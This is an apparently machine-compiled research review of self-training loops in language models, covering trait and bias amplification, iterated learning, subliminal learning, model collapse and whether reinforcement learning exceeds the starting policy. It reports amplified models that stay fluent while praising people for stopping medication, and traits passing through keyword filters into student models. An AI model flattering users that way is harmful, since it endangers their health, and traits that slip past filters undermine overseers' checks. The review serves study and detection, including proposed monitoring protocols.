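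In the chat experiments, small changes in the amount of data could reverse the result. Superstitious optimism grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Larger samples made the outcome steadier without causing growth. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed at roughly the same level, and in another test it lasted for at least 20 rounds.

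Roe and colleagues then repeated the chat settings in which they had seen amplification. The trait grew in 43 of 170 runs when they kept the same seed model and changed only the later random choices, but in only one of 170 when they also retrained the seed model. The second figure makes amplification look more fragile than it is, because many retrained seed models never acquired the trait. For hopelessness, increasing the number of seed examples from 14 to 16 raised the initial score from the 5% threshold to the 40% threshold.

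The document experiments covered bliss, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia. The models wrote free-form text from neutral openings, and this text was the training data for the next round. The clearest cases of growth used only 30 documents per round, and with 50 the trait persisted or decayed. Some of these cases recurred with other batch sizes and learning rates, so growth was less accidental than in the chat experiments.

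### Why preference training was different

In the DPO experiments, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. This imitates users who always prefer the newest version. In the continued version, each round also trained the latest model further, and the reference for the KL penalty changed with it.

A simplified calculation shows why continuing matters. Let d be the difference between the latest and initial models in the log-odds of showing the trait, and suppose one round of training shifts the model by a multiple g of that difference. Then

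$$d_{\text{new}}=(1+g)\,d\ \text{ if training continues},\qquad d_{\text{new}}=g\,d\ \text{ if it restarts}$$

The difference grows for any positive g if training continues, but only for g above 1 if it restarts, because a restarted round has to recreate the whole difference before it can add to it. Suppose the initial model shows a trait in 10% of its answers, the seed model shows it in 20%, and g is 0.5. Continued training raises the share to 27%, 41%, 63% and 87% over four rounds, while restarting lowers it to 14%, 12%, 11% and 10%.

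Only one restarted configuration amplified a trait. It used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, both of which make the shift in each round larger. The score still stopped rising after the second round, and the calculation doesn't explain why.

Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual post-training, but their other results suggest that this alone isn't enough. They found no amplification when they trained one model on its own documents without restarts. Hopelessness under chat fine-tuning grew about as often with restarts (20 of 30 repeated runs) as without them (16 of 30). Training a model only to imitate its own samples gives it no consistent push in any direction. DPO provides that push by contrasting the latest model with an earlier one.

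This also makes early detection hard, because a difference too small to show up in a score can still compound. In the continued runs, trait scores began close to the initial model's and grew later.

### Whether incoherence gives amplification away

When a trait grew stronger, it often ruined the text. The superstitiously optimistic chat model eventually produced little except lucky emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues think this naturally limits the danger, because a model that writes nonsense is easy to notice and of little use.

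Sycophancy is a worrying exception, because some of the amplified models remained fluent while praising people for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Continued DPO also kept coherence scores fairly high in most runs, although sentences became much shorter. A coherence test alone would therefore miss some of the most important cases.

The experiments leave many questions about large-scale training unanswered. The datasets ranged from a few dozen to about a thousand examples, the conversations had a single turn, and all the models came from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The preferences were simulated, and real users may stop liking a trait once it becomes extreme. The traits were also narrow and deliberately implanted, and a model's own habits may behave differently.

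### A political lean that did grow

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a tendency the model already had. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had the model write continuations of these articles, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process for ten rounds. A classifier labeled the political leaning of each synthetic article.

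Before any fine-tuning, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles right-leaning and 47.9% centrist, leaving about 5% left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%, and training on synthetic text raised it to a peak of 67.6% in the sixth round.

Wang and colleagues used deterministic generation, which always gives the same continuation for a given prompt, and this probably contributed. With random sampling, a model that slightly prefers one framing still produces the others some of the time, but if it always takes the most probable words, the less probable framings disappear from the next training set.

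The later measurements are also less reliable than the early ones, because the classifier was trained on real news and some of the later text barely resembles it. One sample article from the tenth round was mostly the words "the president" repeated, and the classifier still gave it a 58% probability of being right-leaning.

The effect of adding real articles depended on the start. When Wang and colleagues included a random 10% of the real articles in every round, the text stayed coherent and the right-leaning share was 41.9% after ten rounds. When they repeated the experiment from a model fine-tuned only on centrist articles, the text again stayed coherent, but the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. They point out that bringing back real data reinforces a bias if the real data is biased.

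They also ran a statistical simulation with 100,000 samples per round to show that bias can grow even when sampling error is negligible. The bias grew when each new model gave extra weight to outputs that were likely under the previous model, but the distribution stayed the same without that extra weight. The simulation therefore shows that favoring likely outputs can amplify bias, but not that ordinary fine-tuning favors them.

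### The theory of iterated learning

Cognitive scientists study similar loops in people. In iterated learning, each person learns a language or a rule from examples that the previous person produced, then produces examples for the next. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply this to language models. Their learners begin each generation with the same prior, P₀(h), which gives each hypothesis h a probability before the learner sees any data d. They then update it by Bayes' rule:

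$$P(h\mid d)\propto p(d\mid h)\,P_0(h)$$

Each learner picks the most probable hypothesis and uses it to generate data for the next learner. Ren and colleagues prove that after enough generations the learners settle on a peak of the prior, such as the hypothesis that was most probable at the start. If a filter between generations rules out some hypotheses, the learners settle on a peak among those that remain.

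A small example shows how the learners' prior can outweigh the starting style. Suppose a flattering style flatters in 70% of answers and a plain style in 30%, and every learner's prior gives the flattering style a 60% probability. Each learner sees two answers from its predecessor. If only one of them flatters, the evidence cancels out and the learner adopts the flattering style because of its prior. A learner with a flattering predecessor therefore switches to the plain style 9% of the time, while one with a plain predecessor switches to the flattering style 51% of the time. In the long run, 85% of learners adopt the flattering style, compared with the 60% probability in the prior.

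With 20 answers per generation, the chance of switching from plain to flattering falls to about 5%, so the plain style typically lasts about 20 generations. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports the same tendency in fine-tuned language models, where passing on 50,000 passages per generation slowed the growth of bias but did not stop it.

The outcome also depends on how each learner chooses a style. If each learner in the example drew one at random according to its updated beliefs, the flattering share would settle at the prior's 60%. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses this kind of result to measure language models' priors, but warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

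Much of the apparent conflict between the experiments goes away if we treat the initial model as the prior. GPT-2 leaned away from the left before Wang and colleagues trained it, so the theory predicts that repeated training will strengthen that lean. Roe and colleagues implanted traits that their initial models mostly lacked, and started every fine-tuning round from those models. In that case, the theory predicts that the traits will decay when each round has little data and last much longer when each round has plenty, which is roughly what happened. The theory doesn't account for the rare runs in which an implanted trait grew.

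Loss of variety follows from the same theory. If a policy can solve a problem in two good ways and uses the first slightly more often, repeated learning can eliminate the second. Ren and colleagues suggest stopping early or adding examples of the second method by hand.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Deleting every answer that shows a trait can fail to remove the trait. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt such as "You love cats" gives a model, the teacher, a preference. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, and a filter removes any completion that refers to cats. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining completions. When the student is then asked 50 questions, such as what its favourite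 animal is, it can name cats more often than it did before training.

The usual explanation is that the teacher and student share a starting model. Let θ₀ be the shared weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, it moves by ηJᵀJΔ, and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

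$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the prompt is about. Matching the teacher's numbers therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher's weights, including the part that produces the love of cats. A student with a different start would respond differently to weight changes, so the same step might not bring it closer to the trait. The argument covers only a small step between similar models, and real training takes many steps.

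Newer evidence shows that a shared start isn't strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models that differed in initial weights, training text, size or architecture. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. The training method may also matter, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

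Bootstrapping nearly always meets the condition most favourable to subliminal learning, because each round's teacher and student descend from the same starting policy. A keyword filter is therefore weak protection against traits carrying over. Subliminal learning does not by itself make a trait stronger than it was in the teacher, so it better explains how a trait can survive filtering than how it grows.

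### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained recursively on their own output lose the rarer parts of the original data and eventually produce poor text, an effect called model collapse. The early experiments mostly used small models, and in the standard version each round's synthetic data replaced all earlier data.

Replacing the data makes losses permanent, because the next model is never trained on a phrasing that one round missed. If the developer adds each new batch to the old data, the phrasing stays in the training set. After nine batches, each as large as the original data, the original examples make up a tenth of the set. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that accumulating data prevented collapse in several kinds of generative model. Wang and colleagues found that it gave almost the same result as keeping 10% of the real articles.

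Other researchers found that training on self-generated data made models better. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* that these studies used different methods from those that found collapse. The studies that found collapse tended to use small models and unguided text generation, and to evaluate the results by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The studies that found improvement used stronger models and carefully designed prompts or filters, and evaluated the results by scores on tasks.

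To find out which difference mattered, they kept the data generation simple and used capable models, OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens, starting from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real text, and then trained on its own output. They measured perplexity on the original training text and the average score on six benchmarks.

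Benchmark scores fell in every setting. The smaller model lost between 0.9 and 1.5 points over three rounds, and the larger lost between 1.7 and 2.2, so a better start didn't reduce the losses. Perplexity was also worse after three rounds, although in one setting the larger model's perplexity improved after the first round. Filtering the synthetic text by the model's own perplexity didn't raise scores above the starting model's, and the variety of the text didn't predict the losses. For both sizes, training on real text gave better average scores than training on synthetic text, which suggests that the training settings didn't cause the losses.

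Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-training succeeds, the gains come from outside intelligence that people build into the data pipeline. Their experiments rule out weak models and the choice of metric as full explanations of the failures. They didn't test a well-designed pipeline on the same models, so their explanation of the successes is an inference, though it agrees with the gains other researchers get from checkers. "Collapse" is also a strong word for a loss of one or two points.

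### Checks after each round

Before the first round, the developer should save the starting policy and write questions that could reveal unwanted traits without asking for them directly. These questions must stay out of training. The developer should compare each later policy with both the starting policy and the previous round's policy. A trait that grows by three points per round may never look alarming in a single round, but the growth adds up to 15 points after five.

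The test also needs enough answers. If a trait appears in about 20% of answers, comparing 200 answers from each of two models can reliably detect a rise of about 12 percentage points, but will miss a rise of eight points about half the time. To detect smaller changes, the developer can take a fixed set of paired answers, one with the trait and one without, and measure the change in how likely the policy is to produce one relative to the other. This measurement is especially useful in continued preference training, where small differences compound.

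The check needs to cover related traits as well as the teacher's own, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up both. The wording of the questions also matters. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that if a teacher loves owls and the student starts naming owls, the usual test can't distinguish an acquired preference from a general tendency to mention owls. Asking which animals the student dislikes would help tell them apart.

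A fixed outside judge, not the policy itself, should grade the policy's traits so that the standard doesn't change with the policy. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found that when models such as GPT-4 repeatedly revised their own work, their estimates of its quality rose much faster than its true quality. People should also read a sample of answers in case the judge misses something.

The developer can measure variety by counting the distinct methods among the correct answers to a fixed set of questions. Perplexity is a poor substitute because repetitive text is easy to predict. In the GPT-2 experiments, average perplexity improved from round to round while the text deteriorated. The developer should also record answer length and sentence length separately, since Roe's DPO models wrote shorter and shorter sentences while their coherence scores held up.

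Ordinary capability benchmarks can show degradation too late. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), models trained repeatedly on synthetic text developed a wider gender gap in identifying people's professions from their biographies, generally before their MMLU scores dropped significantly. The gap stayed roughly level in models trained on human-written text.

If a trait has grown, the developer can train a fresh copy of the starting policy on the latest round's data. If the trait is much weaker in the copy, continued training on the old weights was probably sustaining it, and restarting from the starting policy each round may fix the problem. If the trait is just as strong in the copy, it comes from the data, and the developer has to change how the loop generates or selects answers.

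## Judging whether training went beyond the starting policy

Accuracy can rise after training for different reasons. The policy may give the same correct answers more often, combine skills it already had in new ways, or solve problems the starting policy could not have solved with any practical number of samples. A rise from 10% to 30% could come from any of these.

### What each outcome would look like

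If training only makes existing answers more frequent, pass@1 rises while pass@k at a large k stays level or falls. Suppose the starting policy solves each of 100 questions 5% of the time. Training raises the success rate to 50% on 60 questions and lowers it to zero on the other 40. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 30%, but the starting policy has the higher pass@k from 18 samples onward. At 64 samples, its pass@k is 96%, compared with 60% for the trained policy.

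To show that a policy learned a new combination of skills, researchers need to know which skills it started with, so they usually design the tasks themselves. The starting policy has to perform each skill separately, and the test has to use combinations that were absent from training. A control model trained only on the separate skills also helps. If the control combines them equally well, training on combinations didn't teach the policy to combine them.

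We can show that a solution was out of the starting policy's reach only if that policy fails in a very large number of samples while the trained policy succeeds in a few, with sound reasoning. Even after 1,024 failures, we can be 95% confident only that the starting policy's success rate is below about 0.3%. A new combination may also have been out of reach, so one result can count as both.

### The case that training mostly reweights

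Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and problems with images. For maths, they compared base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO. They drew 128 or 1,024 samples per problem on six benchmarks. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest starting model led its trained version by about nine points with 128 samples.

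They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others. The table shows the results in percent.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
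| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps raised held-out pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one. The next 300 steps added only 3.2 points to held-out pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, while pass@1 on the training problems kept climbing. Most of the lost coverage therefore came after the policy had stopped learning much that carried over to new problems. Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms, and three of them had a held-out pass@256 slightly above the starting policy's, so training doesn't always lower it.

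On AIME 2024, the starting Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained version solved one that the starting model hadn't and failed to solve four that it had.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the starting policy. Part of their evidence is that the trained model's solutions were easy for the starting model to predict, but they tested this on only two problems. The result also shows that the solutions resemble what the starting model would write, but it doesn't measure how often that model would reach a correct one.

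A more serious objection is that a model can succeed by guessing when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The starting model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one sound solution. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with at least one sound solution. On AIME, after removing problems that the model could guess without reasoning, the researchers found sound solutions to five of six hard problems for the starting model and four of six for the trained model.

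Reading solutions can also mislead. In one of the two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then treats 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. The method is sound, but a strict step-by-step check would reject this solution.

The starting models also caught up with the trained ones at large k on programming problems. Guessing can't explain this result, because a solution has to pass every unit test.

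### Whether longer training changes the result

Perhaps 450 steps is too few for a policy to discover anything new. The developers of ProRL trained for much longer. They argue, as *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) summarises it, that prolonged training expands what the model can solve and keeps it ahead of its start. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training with an automatic checker.)

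Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested this on ProRL's models. The two papers share four authors. For each question, the researchers recorded whether the starting model, the trained model, both or neither produced an accepted answer. The comparisons below used between 1,024 and 16,384 samples per question, on maths, science, logic, factual questions and programming.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
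|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses outnumbered gains for every model. For the second version of ProRL the ratio was 3.6 to 1, partly because its starting model had solved 2,563 questions and failed only 841. The rates were much closer, with training losing 6.8% of the solved questions and gaining 5.7% of the failed ones.

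Some of these changes are also luck. If both models solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, each has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 8,192 attempts. The question will then appear as a gain 23% of the time and as a loss 23% of the time. Such luck produces as many gains as losses on average, so it can't explain the net loss.

Lucky guesses are harder to rule out. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%. Random guessing would score 99.97% with that many attempts. Wu and colleagues also found that training made the final answers less varied, so the starting model makes more distinct guesses in the same number of attempts. They acknowledge that their checks may accept a right answer with bad reasoning. The AIME comparison is therefore weak evidence that training destroyed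 an ability.

Results vary by puzzle. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, but both it and the starting model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. That gain is reweighting, though it is enormous for a user who wants one answer. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% to the starting model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% to its 40% with 1,024. On three other puzzles, including a different graph-colouring task, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. The claim made by ProRL's developers therefore holds for some tasks but not in general.

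*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also tracked individual problems through training. Some that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable, while a growing number of others were no longer solved. The researchers then grouped problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded and restricted updates to one group at a time. Updates on the group with no successes raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks, while updates on groups with more successes could lower it. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even as the model learns to solve new ones, and the choice of training problems affects whether those gains last.

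Fine-tuning on solutions from other sources avoids the limits of the policy's own samples. Wu and colleagues compared fine-tuning on a large maths dataset with reinforcement learning on the same data, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B in both cases. Reinforcement learning gave the better pass@1 on Minerva, 40.8% against 36.0%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, fine-tuning reached 66.9%, the starting model 63.2% and reinforcement learning 55.1%. Yue and colleagues saw a similar effect in a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. That model beat its starting model at every number of attempts they tested.

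### Combining skills the policy already has

Benchmarks such as MATH can't show whether a policy learned to combine skills, because nobody outside the developer knows which combinations its pre-training data contained. Yuan, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) by using made-up functions that transform strings of text. They first taught a model to predict the output of each function separately, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another.

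The model learned to handle pairs of functions it hadn't trained on, and then chains of more than two. The ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. On their project page, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on single functions improved the model's performance on those functions but did not teach it to combine them. They also argue that studies such as Yue's get negative results because they test tasks where the starting model already has a high pass@k.

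*OMEGA* (2025) found that after reinforcement learning on two separate maths skills, models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each but usually failed when a problem needed both. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that the opposite order works better, since training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

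Researchers still disagree about whether the starting policy needs some experience of combining skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of arithmetic problems in which each part depends on the previous one. When the warm-up data included two-part chains, reinforcement learning taught the model to solve chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, it didn't help, even though the model could do every part separately. The difficulty of the training problems may explain the conflict with Yuan's result. A policy that has never combined two parts may sometimes solve a two-part chain by chance and earn a reward, but will almost never solve a chain of five.

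The strongest evidence that training can find solutions beyond the starting policy's practical reach comes from an artificial grammar. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a model learned rules for rewriting sequences of symbols, and the researchers could inspect every step it took. On the two hardest groups of problems, the starting policy solved nothing with 1,024 samples per problem. After reinforcement learning, the policy solved such problems within 16 samples. The starting policy already had the individual rules but almost never combined them into a full solution. Training first made the rules more reliable, then joined several of them into valid shortcuts.

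### Conditions for a real gain

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch to know exactly what data the models had seen. Each model had 100 million parameters and learned from ten billion tokens of arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. A program compared every step of a solution with the correct one and counted a right answer with a wrong step as a failure, so lucky guesses couldn't inflate pass@128.

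Zhang and colleagues started with pre-trained models that solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations in 128 attempts, but almost none with 15 to 20. They then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever range they trained on. Training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on the harder problems, including those with 15 to 20, by up to 42 points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too far beyond what the model could already do.

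They infer that pre-training must leave room for improvement and that the training problems must lie at what they call the edge of competence, where the policy usually fails but occasionally succeeds when given many attempts. As the policy improves, this edge moves, and problems it once couldn't solve can become useful for training.

A related experiment tested how much exposure to a new setting a starting policy needs. In these word problems, the same calculation might concern animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When the simplest problems from a setting made up none of the pre-training data, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's reasoning to that setting. With 1%, transfer worked even for problems with 20 operations. The threshold probably depends on the model and the data, since 1% of ten billion tokens is still 100 million.

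Zhang and colleagues also tried mid-training, which here meant further pre-training on problems of 11 to 14 operations before reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using more of that computation for mid-training worked better on problems of 11 to 14 operations, while using more for reinforcement learning worked better on problems of 15 to 20.

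This largely reconciles the two sides. Yue and colleagues tested mostly maths and programming, which pre-training covers heavily, and found that training reweighted answers the starting policy could already produce. The experiments that found new abilities used tasks with room to improve and training problems that the starting policy could occasionally solve. But those tasks were artificial, with clean rules, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary training meets the same conditions.

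*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) maintains that ordinary reinforcement learning can only use, preserve or lose what the starting policy already contains, while the grammar study rejects the idea that training merely reweights complete solutions. Both agree that the starting policy provides the individual steps. Their disagreement is partly about whether it already contains a solution if it can perform each step but almost never combines them.

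### The same training from different starts

If the starting policy determines how much training can achieve, changing the start should change the result. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a game where players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for 250 steps with identical settings. Both began with low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%.

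Qwen more often checked intermediate results, abandoned a failing approach, set a smaller goal or worked backwards from the target than Llama did. To test whether these habits caused the difference in performance, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that used them, then briefly fine-tuned Llama on these solutions before reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen's performance.

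Llama did as well after fine-tuning on examples that showed the right habits but ended in wrong answers as it did after fine-tuning on correct solutions. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholder text left it at roughly 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone didn't help. Wrong solutions can evidently be good warm-up data if they teach the policy to notice errors and try again, because the checker can then reward the attempts that succeed.

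The first experiment used Countdown problems for both stages, so Gandhi and colleagues also selected general maths documents that showed the same habits. Another model rewrote these as questions, reasoning and answers without adding or removing the habits, and Llama trained on the resulting 8.3 million tokens. Llama again matched Qwen after reinforcement learning, while a control set without the habits brought little improvement. This is good evidence that the habits mattered for Countdown, but the game rewards trial and error, which favours them. Accuracy also can't show whether Llama solved problems after reinforcement learning that the fine-tuned model could never have solved.

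### When random rewards work

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a case where the reward seemed hardly to matter. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measured its accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set. Correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points. Random rewards, which carried no information about the answers, raised it by 21.4 points, rewards for incorrect answers by 24.1, and rewards for format alone by 13.8.

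*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards improved Llama and OLMo-2 models little or made them worse, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, which came out after the model. A researcher who tested a new kind of reward only on Qwen and MATH-500 could easily mistake a property of the starting policy for a success of the method.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which stops one update from changing a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20% anyway, since probabilities stop at 1, so the limit restrains only its decreases. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, so on balance it becomes more likely. In Qwen, this would strengthen an existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to help with maths.

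Another possible explanation is that the model memorised the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* notes that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean benchmark. But some researchers have reported gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family, and they calculate that the clipping effect is too small to explain those gains. The cause is therefore still unsettled.

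The size of the gains is also uncertain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, tested the starting models in ways that understated their ability. If a few worked examples in the prompt raise the starting model's accuracy as much as training does, the training may only have taught the model how to respond to the test.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to estimate how much performance further training can bring out of a starting model when the rewards carry no information about correctness. In its experiments with OLMo-2, the effect of this training depended on both the starting model and the prompt's content.

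### A test protocol

A developer who wants to claim that a training method goes beyond the starting policy should test it on several starting policies. These should come from at least two model families and include two versions of one model that differ only in their warm-up data. Every run should use the same training problems, number of updates and samples per problem.

Each starting policy should also be trained a second time with random rewards, given to the same share of answers as the checker accepts. The run with correct rewards has to beat this control. Correct rewards raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did. A third run that rewards only the format can show how much of the gain comes from answers that are easier for the checker to parse.

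The test problems have to be newer than the models' training data or come from a program that generates fresh ones, and their answers should be hard to guess. The developer can divide them into problems like those in training, new combinations of skills that the starting policy can perform separately, and problems that the starting policy has failed 1,024 times. For the last group, the developer needs to draw another 1,024 samples from the starting policy before comparing it with the trained one. A policy that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 36% chance of failing the whole first batch, so without the second batch it could be mistaken for one that can't solve the problem.

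The developer should draw the same number of samples from both policies, using the prompt and temperature that worked best for each on a separate set of problems. Trained policies often write longer answers, so the developer should also compare the two policies at equal numbers of generated tokens. If the trained policy's answers are four times as long, 1,024 of them use about as many tokens as 4,096 answers from the starting policy.

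Someone who doesn't know which policy wrote the answers should check the reasoning for any problem that a policy solves less than 5% of the time. The developer can then redraw the pass@k curves, counting only solutions with sound reasoning. If the starting policy's lead at large k disappears, it came from lucky guesses.

The developer should count the problems gained and lost as well as the total. If 20 problems change status, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. It also helps to repeat the count at several checkpoints. In one of Wu and colleagues' runs, pass@256 on 675 competition problems fell from 88.0% to 86.7% in the first 30 steps and to 79.7% by step 300, so the method looks much more destructive at the last checkpoint than at an early one.
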